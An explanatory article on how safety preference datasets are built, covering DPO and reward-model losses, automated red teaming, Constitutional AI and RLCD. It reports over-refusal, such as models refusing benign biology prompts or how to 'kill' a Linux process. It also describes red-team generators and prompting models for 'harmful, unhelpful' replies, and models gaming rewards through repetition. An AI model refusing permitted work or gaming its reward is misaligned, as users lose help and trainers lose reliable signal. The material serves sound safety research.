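# Automatic generation of harmful instructions and rejected responses for preference datasets

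## What a safety preference pair is and which parts a model can write

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word across a huge body of text. That text includes abuse, bad advice and instructions for crimes, and a model with only this training will continue any of it. Developers then train the model further to answer questions usefully and refuse some requests. Much of this later training uses comparisons, each consisting of a request, two responses and a label showing which response is better. A preference dataset is a collection of many such comparisons. In a safety preference dataset, most of the requests are harmful instructions, meaning requests that a model should refuse or answer only in a safe way, and the worse response is usually the one that does what the request asks.

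Models have long written some of this text. *SAFER-INSTRUCT* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) describes how crowd workers built the datasets that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022 by writing messages to a model and choosing between two of its replies. For one set of about 40,000 items, the workers alone cost at least $60,000. Since then, researchers have gradually used models to do the workers' tasks too, and some tasks have proved much harder to automate than others.

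### The triple

Each entry in a preference dataset is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) containing a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. In an invented example, the prompt x is "My flatmate keeps a diary. How do I read it without her finding out?" The winning response y_w might be "I won't help with that, since the diary is private. If something between you is worrying you, I can help you raise it with her." The losing response y_l might be "Wait until she goes out, and put it back exactly as you found it."

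The two responses in a pair are usually called the chosen response and the rejected response. These names are relative. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response is often just better than the rejected one, not correct in any absolute sense. The contrast tends to be starker in safety data. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, give the standard reading, in which the rejected response (y_l) contains harmful or prohibited content and the chosen response (y_w) appropriately refuses to supply it.

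### From a pair to a change in the model

The simplest way to use the diary example is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. SFT takes x and y_w and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in y_w given what precedes it. It does not use the rejected response.

A reward model is trained on both the chosen and the rejected response. It is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score, r. The training assumes that the chosen response is preferred with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for the chosen response gives about 73%. Training lowers −ln σ(r_w − r_l) over all the pairs, which raises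 the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

The finished reward model then guides reinforcement learning. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This route uses the diary instructions only to train the reward model, so the language model never trains on them directly.

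*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, known as DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. It needs a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference. For each response, take the log of its probability under the model in training and subtract the log of its probability under the reference:

a = ln π(y_w | x) − ln π_ref(y_w | x)

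b = ln π(y_l | x) − ln π_ref(y_l | x)

loss = −ln σ( β (a − b) )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and a and b are the log-ratios of the chosen and the rejected response. The developer sets the constant β to balance fitting the preferences against staying near the reference model.

Before training, the two models are identical, so a and b are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose a is +2 and b is −3 after some steps. The diary refusal is now about seven times as likely as it was before training, and the diary instructions are about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.622, and the loss falls to about 0.474.

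Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight of σ(−β(a − b)). The weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to about 0.38 in the example, so pairs the model already ranks correctly affect training less than pairs it ranks wrongly. One source of DPO's later problems is that the loss depends only on a − b. If a were −1 and b were −6, the loss would still be 0.474, even though the refusal would have become less likely than before training.

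### Four jobs

A person or a model has to write the instruction, the chosen response and the rejected response, and decide which response is better. A developer can automate any of these tasks without automating the others. In Anthropic's 2022 data, a model wrote both responses, and people wrote the instructions and decided which response was better.

Deciding which response is better is probably the easiest part to hand over to a model. Lambert observes that people and models alike find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person provides the preference labels, relies on this difference. Some builders skip the judging and apply a fixed rule. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists as a common practice treating the stronger model's response as chosen and the response of the model being trained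 as rejected.

A model that has already had safety training is well suited to writing the chosen response, because it already tends to refuse or redirect harmful requests. A model without that training does this badly. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, initially used responses from an early version of Mistral-7B, which complied with so many harmful requests that the data had too few refusals. To make up the shortfall, the dataset added 5,200 examples from Gemma-2-27B, which was told to decline in varied ways, for instance by explaining consequences or offering a different kind of help.

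The harmful instruction and the rejected response are harder to get from a model. Safety training lowers the probability of text like the diary instructions, so a safety-trained model asked for such text tends to return something like the chosen response instead. Asking it for a hundred harmful requests works little better, because that looks like a harmful request too. In 2023, Shi and colleagues named this as a central obstacle, citing GPT-4 as a capable model whose safeguards made both kinds of text hard to get. The models that write best are therefore often the least likely to produce these two parts of the dataset. Most methods since then work around this by using a less guarded model or by starting from harmful text that people had already written.

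The shortage can also go unnoticed in a finished dataset. If the source of rejected responses refuses the request, the pair still has two responses and a label, but both responses are safe. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, found such pairs in Hausa, a West African language. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on 3,000 translated pairs that people had corrected, then on those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. The model refused 11.0% of harmless prompts both times, and the other measures hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the added pairs contrasting two safe responses of different quality, which gives a contrastive loss little signal. That seems right but incomplete, because the added pairs also contained uncorrected machine-translation errors. The model also refused every harmful test prompt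 before DPO training, so the experiment could not have shown an improvement in refusing harmful prompts.

A response is on-policy if it comes from the model being trained and off-policy if it comes from any other source. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, to cover the current family of models. The argument for on-policy data is that DPO shifts the probability of particular texts, and there is little point in suppressing a text that the model would never have produced.

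Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether responses are on-policy, meaning that they come from the model being trained. According to Lambert, work around the open model Tülu 3 in 2024 indicated that some of them should be. A rival theory, Delta Learning, holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than where the responses came from. In line with this theory, the developers of two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected ones from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. For safety data, on-policy unsafe responses also become harder to collect as a model becomes safer, because it produces fewer of them.

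### Why train on an unsafe response at all

Imitating safe responses doesn't require anyone to produce or store anything harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning data with only about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The argument against relying on it starts from the fact that the SFT loss has no term that pushes down the probability of y_l. *ORPO* (2024) reports a small test in which OPT-350M, a small language model, was fine-tuned on only the chosen responses from an Anthropic preference dataset. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher. This is not very surprising, since two responses to the same prompt share a topic and much of their wording. A result from a model this small may not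 carry over to current models, but the loss has no penalty on rejected responses at any model size.

There is also some evidence that bad examples are unusually informative. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) identifies a critical phase of training in which each added negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as each added positive one, though this result concerns accuracy rather than safety. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues generally that prohibitions are finite and separately checkable, so training on them can settle on a stable boundary, whereas training on preferences cannot. The claim that prohibitions are finite is weak, because the diary request alone can be paraphrased endlessly. Prohibitions also don't prevent excessive refusal, since a model that refused every request would satisfy them all.

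Harmful responses are safe to train on only with a loss that treats them as rejected. *Two to Tango* (2026) warns that using them as ordinary fine-tuning targets would train the model towards harm, and that an update which uses them directly must lower their likelihood. DPO does this through the minus sign before b, the term for the rejected response. Warnings inside the text are no substitute for such a loss. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), models fine-tuned on material such as insecure code, wrapped in warnings not to use it, produced that material about as often as models fine-tuned on it without warnings.

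### Over-refusal

The opposite error is over-refusal, or refusing a harmless request. Lambert gives the example of a chat model from around the 2023 release of Llama 2 that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Researchers now test for over-refusal with sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts containing risky-looking words (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026).

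Lambert thinks over-refusal has become less of a problem, and that is probably true in everyday chat, but it is plainly still a problem in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave each model twelve benign biology prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of the full prompt set, which also included prompts outside the benign tier. Training on preference pairs may not be the cause, since, as Lambert says, system prompts and separate safety filters also produce refusals.

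Still, safety data can cause over-refusal. *RISA* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a few safety demonstrations help but too many make models refuse safe prompts. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models trained on correctly labelled data may still reject harmless queries.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) tested five models on 12,077 Arabic prompts written by people. Within 10 to 30 steps of fine-tuning on refusals alone, every model was refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts. Models trained on the best mixtures of refusals and helpful answers refused about 90 to 93% of harmful prompts and 14 to 23% of harmless ones.

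Adding DPO, with its unsafe rejected responses, then reduced one type of error in each model but increased the other. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refused fewer harmless prompts (13.7%, down from 18.6%) but also fewer harmful ones (89.5%, down from 92.4%). Llama refused more of both, reaching 31.3% of harmless prompts and 96.2% of harmful ones.

In the Hausa experiment, SFT on the 3,000 corrected examples left the model refusing 40.5% of harmless prompts, and DPO cut that to 11.0%. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when. But it is at least as plausible that DPO undid much of the SFT, because the model had refused 9.6% before SFT, and its scores for helpfulness and Hausa quality also returned close to their original levels after DPO. The unsafe response does not look indispensable in either experiment, and both suggest that the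 balance between harmful and harmless prompts matters at least as much.

Pairs can address over-refusal if the refusal is the rejected response instead of the chosen one. Zbib and colleagues included pairs like this for harmless prompts, with a helpful answer as the chosen response. A model with heavy safety training is an excellent source of rejected responses for these pairs.

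## 2022: models write test prompts and judge responses

Models took over two of these four jobs in 2022. In February, researchers at DeepMind and New York University had one language model write questions to provoke bad behaviour in another. In December, Anthropic had a model decide which of two responses was less harmful. Neither group built preference pairs with reliably unsafe rejected responses, although both had the material to do so.

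### A model that writes the questions

Red teaming means looking for inputs that make a model behave badly. People had mostly written those inputs by hand, which limited their number and variety. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the process with three models. A generator writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability r that the answer is offensive. The method keeps the questions whose answers the classifier flags.

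The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, which was also the generator. The classifier was a much smaller Gopher model fine-tuned on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. People therefore still decided what counted as offensive, through the dataset's labels.

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions, and the last three all build on the first:

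- **Zero-shot.** Gopher received only the start of a numbered list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and continued it. The researchers sampled until they had 500,000 different questions.
- **Few-shot.** They inserted five of those questions into the list before asking for another, favouring ones that had worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(r/T), with T set to 0.1, so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1.
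- **Supervised learning.** They fine-tuned the generator on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, making a single pass through the data to preserve variety.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the supervised model, they rewarded the generator with −ln(1 − r) for each question. This is about 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. A penalty with weight α discouraged the generator from drifting away from its starting point.

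The zero-shot questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or in 18,444 cases. The low rate matters little when generating another hundred thousand questions takes only computing time. But the count is probably less exact than it looks. The classifier was right about 84.5% of the time on human-written conversations, and when real failures are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total even at a modest rate. Perez and colleagues recommend that people or other classifiers check the flagged cases if false alarms are common.

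### Difficulty against diversity

The other three methods drew offensive replies more often, usually by generating questions that were more alike. The table measures this similarity with Self-BLEU, which is based on how much wording a question shares with its closest match among 1,000 others from the same source. A higher score means more repetition.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Questions that were themselves offensive |
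|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Paid workers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

With the weakest penalty for drifting, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to produce a nasty reply, so the generator learned to ask this repeatedly. The reward scores each question separately, so the thousandth question about invisibility scores as high as the first, and only the penalty preserves any variety. A large safety dataset built from these questions would still cover very little.

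Reinforcement learning with the strongest penalty produced slightly more successes and slightly more repetition than the paid workers. The workers relied much more on being offensive themselves. The generated questions also exposed failures the workers had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

Difficulty reduces diversity less than it appears to in the table. In a further test, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher wrote questions by the few-shot method, with T lowered so that the examples were almost always ones that had drawn offensive replies. Its questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time with a Self-BLEU of 33.7, better than the paid workers on both measures. Its zero-shot questions had scored 4.3% and 32.5, so the success rate tripled with hardly any loss of variety, but 36.1% of the questions were now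 offensive themselves. A preference for hard questions therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the collapse onto one topic, which probably comes from optimising the generator's weights against a reward. The few-shot method may avoid this collapse because it keeps drawing fresh examples from a large pool.

Changing the heading of the list was enough to change the subject of the questions. When the list was headed as questions about a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some of those numbers were real.

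Most of these questions are not harmful instructions in the sense that matters for preference data. Asking what someone would do if invisible, for example, is small talk that calls for a pleasant answer. The target was also a 2022 chatbot that relied on a written prompt for its good behaviour, so its failure rates are little guide to those of current models. The loop produces a prompt (x) and an unsafe reply from the target model itself (an on-policy y_l), but no chosen response. Perez and colleagues suggested training the target to make its bad replies less likely, but left that to future work.

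### Constitutional AI: draft, critique and revision

Anthropic's method, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), supplies the safe response. It aims to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. Instead of labels, people wrote a few worked examples and a "constitution" of short principles in plain language.

The first stage starts from a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, so it tends to comply with harmful requests. With the diary request from earlier, it would run roughly like this:

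1. The model writes a draft, perhaps advising the user to wait until the flatmate goes out.
2. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful in the draft. The model writes a critique, for instance that reading the diary would invade the flatmate's privacy.
3. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model produces a revision that declines and suggests talking to the flatmate.
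4. The revision takes the place of the draft, and the cycle repeats with another randomly chosen principle.

Bai and colleagues ran four revision cycles for each prompt. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and called the result SL-CAI. People had written 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a pretrained model had generated the other 140,335, just over three-quarters of the total, after seeing a few examples. The use of model-generated prompts attracted much less attention than the principles did.

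Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one published example, about shoplifting, the second critique described the answer as perfect, while the fourth included an objection that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although no child was involved. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts, and the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Asking for a revision without a critique made little difference for large models but led to worse revisions from small ones. The researchers kept the critiques mainly to make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

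### A judged pair of samples

The second stage creates the preference pairs. SL-CAI writes two responses to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model then receives the conversation, both responses labelled (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles chosen at random, such as a request to pick the less harmful response. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to the answers "(A)" and "(B)".

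This produced one comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a preference model (also called a reward model) on the mixture. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts plus another 491,142 generated red-team prompts and 474,300 generated prompts about ordinary tasks. People had written only about 6% of the red-team prompts in this step.

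The rejected response in these pairs is the worse of two samples, but it may still be safe. SL-CAI has already learned to imitate safe revisions, so it would probably decline the diary request both times, perhaps more abruptly in one response. The first-stage drafts were much more likely to be unsafe, but Bai and colleagues did not use them in the pairs. In 2023, researchers tried to get an unsafe rejected response by prompting a model separately for a safe and an unsafe response.

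Near-ties are less of a problem here than they might be, because the labels can express them. If the feedback model gives response A a probability p, the preference model's loss becomes

loss = −p ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) ln σ(r_B − r_A)

where r_A and r_B are now the preference model's scores for the two responses. The loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = p, which means a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). A near-tie with p = 0.55 calls for a gap of only 0.2. A hard label, which sets p to 1, rewards an ever larger gap however similar the two responses are. Bai and colleagues found that these soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities matched its actual accuracy fairly well.

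That match broke down when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually included a clear choice, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. The tighter clamp limits the target difference between two responses' scores to about 0.41. Without clamping, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

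### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and chose the better answer to each message. Bai and colleagues turned 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The model trained in both stages was more harmless than SL-CAI, and at a given level of helpfulness it was also more harmless than models trained on human labels of harm.

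This was an important result, but the test conditions favoured the new method. The crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The rival model had learned from older human labels, collected without that instruction, and the researchers say those labels probably rewarded evasion. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come from better labelling instructions, regardless of whether humans or a model did the labelling.

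Models overtrained with reinforcement learning responded to most red-team prompts by scolding users or adding stock reassurance, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is much the same failure as the questions about invisibility, since in both cases a model kept repeating something that scored well. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also credit soft labels and the use of many principles with making the responses better and more varied.

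People still wrote the principles (in an ad hoc way, the researchers admit), the worked examples and the first 42,496 red-team prompts, and they provided all the helpfulness labels.

### The first draft as the rejected response

One way to get a stronger contrast is to use the unused drafts as rejected responses and their revisions as chosen ones. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) does this. It mistakenly credits the idea to Anthropic's paper, whose own pairs came from two fresh samples. "Constitutional" preference data can therefore contain either kind of pair.

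Hugging Face generated the drafts with Mistral-7B-Instruct, partly because that model had few safeguards and so produced unsafe drafts. It used about 21,300 prompts for fine-tuning on revisions and another 21,300 for DPO preference pairs. Some critiques missed the harm in a draft, and some revisions opened with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response". If such a revision is used in a preference pair, DPO may train the model to favour the phrase along with the refusal.

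The published safety test was too small to show whether the pairs helped. The model trained on them avoided undesirable content on all ten red-team prompts, compared with five for a baseline without the constitutional data. But a model fine-tuned only on the revisions also scored ten. When the testers added a well-known jailbreak prompt, the model trained on the pairs and the revisions-only model both scored five.

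Larger experiments outside safety had mixed results. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 general prompts as the rejected responses. GPT-4-turbo lightly revised each answer to make the chosen one. For comparison, GPT-4-turbo also judged pairs of Llama's answers, much as in Anthropic's second stage. Training with DPO raised scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 0.55 points with the revisions and 4.00 with the judged pairs. With a different loss, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately, scores rose by 7.65 points with the revisions and 4.65 with the judged pairs. The differences were smaller on a later version of the test.

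D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the gains to revisions that stay close to their drafts, which leaves fewer accidental differences for the model to learn. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch instead, DPO made the model worse. This argument probably applies only partly to safety. Turning the diary instructions into a refusal changes nearly every word, so the pair differs in length, tone and format as well as in harm.

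A draft can also be too good to serve as a useful rejected response. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, trained GPT-4.1-mini with DPO on 1,364 pairs of drafts and revisions. Its average score for following 12 principles, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 1.68 to 1.70. Fine-tuning on 1,664 revisions raised it to 4.60. The DPO run's learning-rate multiplier, which was only a twentieth as large, may partly explain the difference. The model had also been shown the principles when it wrote its drafts, and similar drafts averaged about 4.6 in the main tests. Both responses in a pair therefore probably followed the principles much better than the model did without seeing them, so the contrast between the two could teach it little about closing the rest of the gap. Many of the principles concerned matters such as avoiding anthropocentrism, so the result is only indirect evidence about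 safety.

Other reproductions kept Anthropic's design, in which a judge chooses between two sampled responses. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) sampled two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, using more randomness for one so that they would differ, and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between them. In fewer than 1% of cases, the judge failed to decide.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) used the same design with Llama 3-8B and had GPT-4o judge the pairs. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe response, fell from 71% to 42%, while a general helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. The baseline had been through neither stage, so these figures don't show how much the pairs contributed.

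Zhang's worked example also shows how weak the contrast between preferred and rejected responses can be. The prompt is a question about successful bank robbers, and neither response helps with a robbery. GPT-4o preferred the response that declined because the question would take too much research, which is a poor reason for a safety-trained model to learn. The finished model sometimes repeated its closing pleasantries, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the first-stage revisions. Zhang concludes that small models may be unable to improve themselves in this way, but filtering could fix a fault in the training text.

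More recent work has moved critique and revision from dataset creation into the model's answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a draft, criticise it against principles the deployer supplies, and revise it in a single response. On Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, a model judge preferred the new method to a reproduction of Constitutional AI 77% of the time on unfamiliar principles. The rate was 59% on financial questions when the Constitutional AI model also had the principles in its prompt. These comparisons test how well a model adapts to new rules, which the 2022 method was not designed to do. On plainly harmful requests with no principles supplied, the attack success rate was 7.5% both before and after the new training.

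## 2023: prompting a model for a safe and an unsafe response

Constitutional AI sampled both responses in a pair from the same prompt, so they were often about equally harmful. In 2023, researchers began to make the two responses differ by prompting a model once for a safe response and once for an unsafe one. The prompts then determine the label, so nobody has to judge the pair.

### One request, two prompts

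Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, applied this idea to LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. The name is short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. LLaMA had no training beyond predicting text, so the researchers gave it a transcript ending with a cue for the assistant to reply. RLCD adds a few words of description to that cue. With the diary request, it would work roughly like this:

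1. One copy of the prompt describes the coming reply as a "harmless, helpful response". The model might write that a diary is private and suggest talking to the flatmate.
2. The other copy says "harmful, unhelpful response" instead. The model might suggest waiting until the flatmate goes out.
3. The first reply becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected response, whatever they actually contain.
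4. The finished pair keeps the original request, without either description.

Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, based on the 16 principles Anthropic's judge used, and picked one pair at random for each request. They trained a reward model on the results and used it to train the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted quality, here harmlessness. The two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. If the negative prompt asked for a "short, harmful response", the rejected responses would tend to be shorter, and the reward model could do well just by preferring longer responses. Later work on shortcut learning found that this kind of accidental cue can make a model less safe. They suggest that the second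 rule often deserves more attention, because even small hints in the prompts had a large effect.

Similar wording doesn't prevent every side effect. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the model soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry" because this raised its reward, so the researchers removed many of those mentions. In another experiment, the descriptions mentioned only harm, and the trained model often gave irrelevant replies. Such replies are rarely harmful, so training on a contrast in harmlessness alone does little to discourage them.

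### The argument about label noise

The argument for RLCD is that near-ties between responses produce bad labels. In one of the paper's examples, two ordinary samples both helped a user smear someone, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. About 60% of the judge's labels were less decisive than that.

An invented example shows how much near-ties could lower label accuracy. Suppose that 60% of ordinary pairs are near-ties, which the judge labels at chance, and that it labels 90% of the others correctly. Then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 66% of its labels are correct. If contrasting prompts reduce near-ties to 10% of pairs, and the judge labels 95% of the others correctly, the share rises to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 90.5%. If each wrong label cancels out a correct one, 100 ordinary pairs leave a net 32 correct labels, and 100 contrasting pairs leave 81.

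Yang and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical model in which response quality varies around an average set by the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's estimate of that quality has a random error of the same size. The judge labels 75% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 52.8% of pairs that differ in quality by 0.2 or less. If contrasting prompts move the two averages 3 points apart, labelling by prompt is correct for about 98% of all pairs and 57.4% of the close ones. If the prompts make no difference to the responses, labelling by prompt is correct half the time.

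The labels are cleaner, but the reward model learns from unusually good and bad responses and will later have to score ordinary ones. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, describe this as a trade-off between label errors and a shift in the distribution of responses. They instead sample one response normally and then ask the model for a better or worse version of it, so that only one response in the pair is unusual.

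Real labels were much less accurate than those in the invented example. Yang and colleagues checked them with a separate reward model trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. On harmlessness, it agreed with 54% of RLCD's labels when the 7B LLaMA wrote the responses and 60% when a 30B version did. For labels from AI feedback, the figures were 44% and 46%.

The human data is a poor standard for judging the 7B labels, which by that standard were barely better than chance. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that Anthropic's workers had chosen as more harmless. They classed 43.7% as harmful, chosen only because the alternative was worse, and 44.5% as failures to give a meaningful answer. Only 11.8% contained an acceptable refusal or explanation. A reward model trained on such choices may have partly learned to prefer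 meaningless answers, so its disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

### What the human comparisons found

Human raters compared the finished models in pairs, on 200 examples per pair. The table gives the harmlessness scores, which add up to 9 for each pair, so a tie is 4.5 each. The model being trained was always the 7B LLaMA, and only the model that generated the data changed.

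| RLCD compared with | Data from the 7B model | Data from the 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 5.62 to 3.38 | 4.71 to 4.29 |
| Fine-tuning on the safe responses only | 4.51 to 4.49 | 4.80 to 4.20 |
| LLaMA without further training | 5.44 to 3.56 | 5.59 to 3.41 |

RLCD's lead over AI feedback shrank from 2.24 points to 0.42 with the larger model. Its lead over the untrained LLaMA grew slightly, so the gap probably narrowed because AI feedback improved. At 7B, AI feedback scored no better against RLCD than the untrained model did, so RLCD's biggest win was over a very weak baseline.

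A relabelling experiment supports this reading. Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses but had LLaMA judge which was better, as in AI feedback. When the 7B model produced the data, GPT-4 rated the model trained on the original labels more harmless than the one trained on the new labels 86.0% of the time. With the 30B model, this fell to 54.6%. The smaller model could write a better and a worse response but could not reliably tell which was which. This is an exception to Lambert's observation that judging is easier than writing, although RLCD only needs one response to be worse than the other, which is easier than writing a good one. Contrasting prompts therefore seem most useful when a developer lacks a competent judge.

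The unsafe responses appear to add less when RLCD is compared with fine-tuning on the safe responses alone. With 7B data, human raters saw practically no difference in harmlessness between the two methods, though GPT-4 preferred RLCD 69.7% of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with Llama 2-7B. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, a scoring model rated the starting model's harmfulness at 9.75. Training on safe responses alone reduced this to 5.45, and RLCD reduced it to 5.04. Most of the improvement seems to come from prompting for safe behaviour and then training on the resulting responses.

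### Later tests of the labels

Labelling responses by the prompt that produced them has become more reliable as models have improved at following instructions. In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to compare deliberately harmful responses with ordinary ones from the same model. GPT-4o chose the harmful response in 11.4% of comparisons when a 2B Gemma model wrote the responses, 4.3% for LLaMA-3-8B and 1.2% for Qwen2.5-32B.

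Judges have improved too. For the same three models, responses after RLCD training were more harmless than the starting model's 83%, 85% and 89% of the time. Constitutional AI's labelling method reached 79%, 83% and 88%, while a more careful procedure with a 70B judge reached 83%, 88% and 91%. The best results (92%, 93% and 96%) came from starting with contrasting pairs and gradually moving on to ordinary judged pairs. Lin and colleagues conclude that clean, easy pairs are not enough, because the reward model must also handle close cases.

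A chat model may follow the negative prompt less faithfully than a base model does. *PopAlign* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used RLCD-style prompts with Yi-34B-Chat and checked the labels on a sample of the resulting pairs. The labels matched GPT-4's judgments for 75.5% of the pairs and a separate reward model's for 56.5%. With prompts that had the model think first about what would make a response good or bad, these figures rose to 91.5% and 85.5%.

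They then trained the smaller Yi-6B-Chat on the RLCD pairs and compared it with their own method's model on harmlessness. The RLCD-trained model won 35.9% of the time, whereas Yi-6B-Chat without the extra training won 48.4%. Training on the pairs therefore seems to have made the chat model more harmful. One likely reason is that the requests came from a general-purpose dataset, so few of the pairs were examples of how to handle a harmful request.

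Liu and colleagues also doubted that the prompts could be trusted to produce the right order, and they added a check that needs no separate judge. It measures how much more likely each response is under the positive prompt (p₊) than under the negative one (p₋):

R = ln [π(y_w | p₊) / π(y_w | p₋)] − ln [π(y_l | p₊) / π(y_l | p₋)]

If the diary refusal is 20 times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one, and the diary instructions are a fifth as likely, R is 3.0 + 1.6 = 4.6. If the negative prompt had also produced a refusal, and that refusal were 18 times as likely under the positive prompt, R would be only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues used R to set how large a gap DPO should open between the two responses. GPT-4 compared the resulting model with one trained without the score. It preferred the model trained with the score in 30% of comparisons and the other in 17%, with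 the rest tied.

They point out that the rejected response only has to be less safe than the chosen one, so the method can also work on models with safety training. The risk is that many pairs will contain two safe responses, as happened in the Hausa experiment.

### Other labels fixed in advance

RLCD is one of several methods that label a response as chosen or rejected according to how it was produced. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes asking a model for a response worth ten out of ten and another worth a lower score. In Wang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4's judgments matched 88.0% of the labels when a larger model's response was chosen over a smaller one's, but only 55.5% when a revision was chosen over its draft. So for general requests, asking for a revision often failed to produce a clearly better response.

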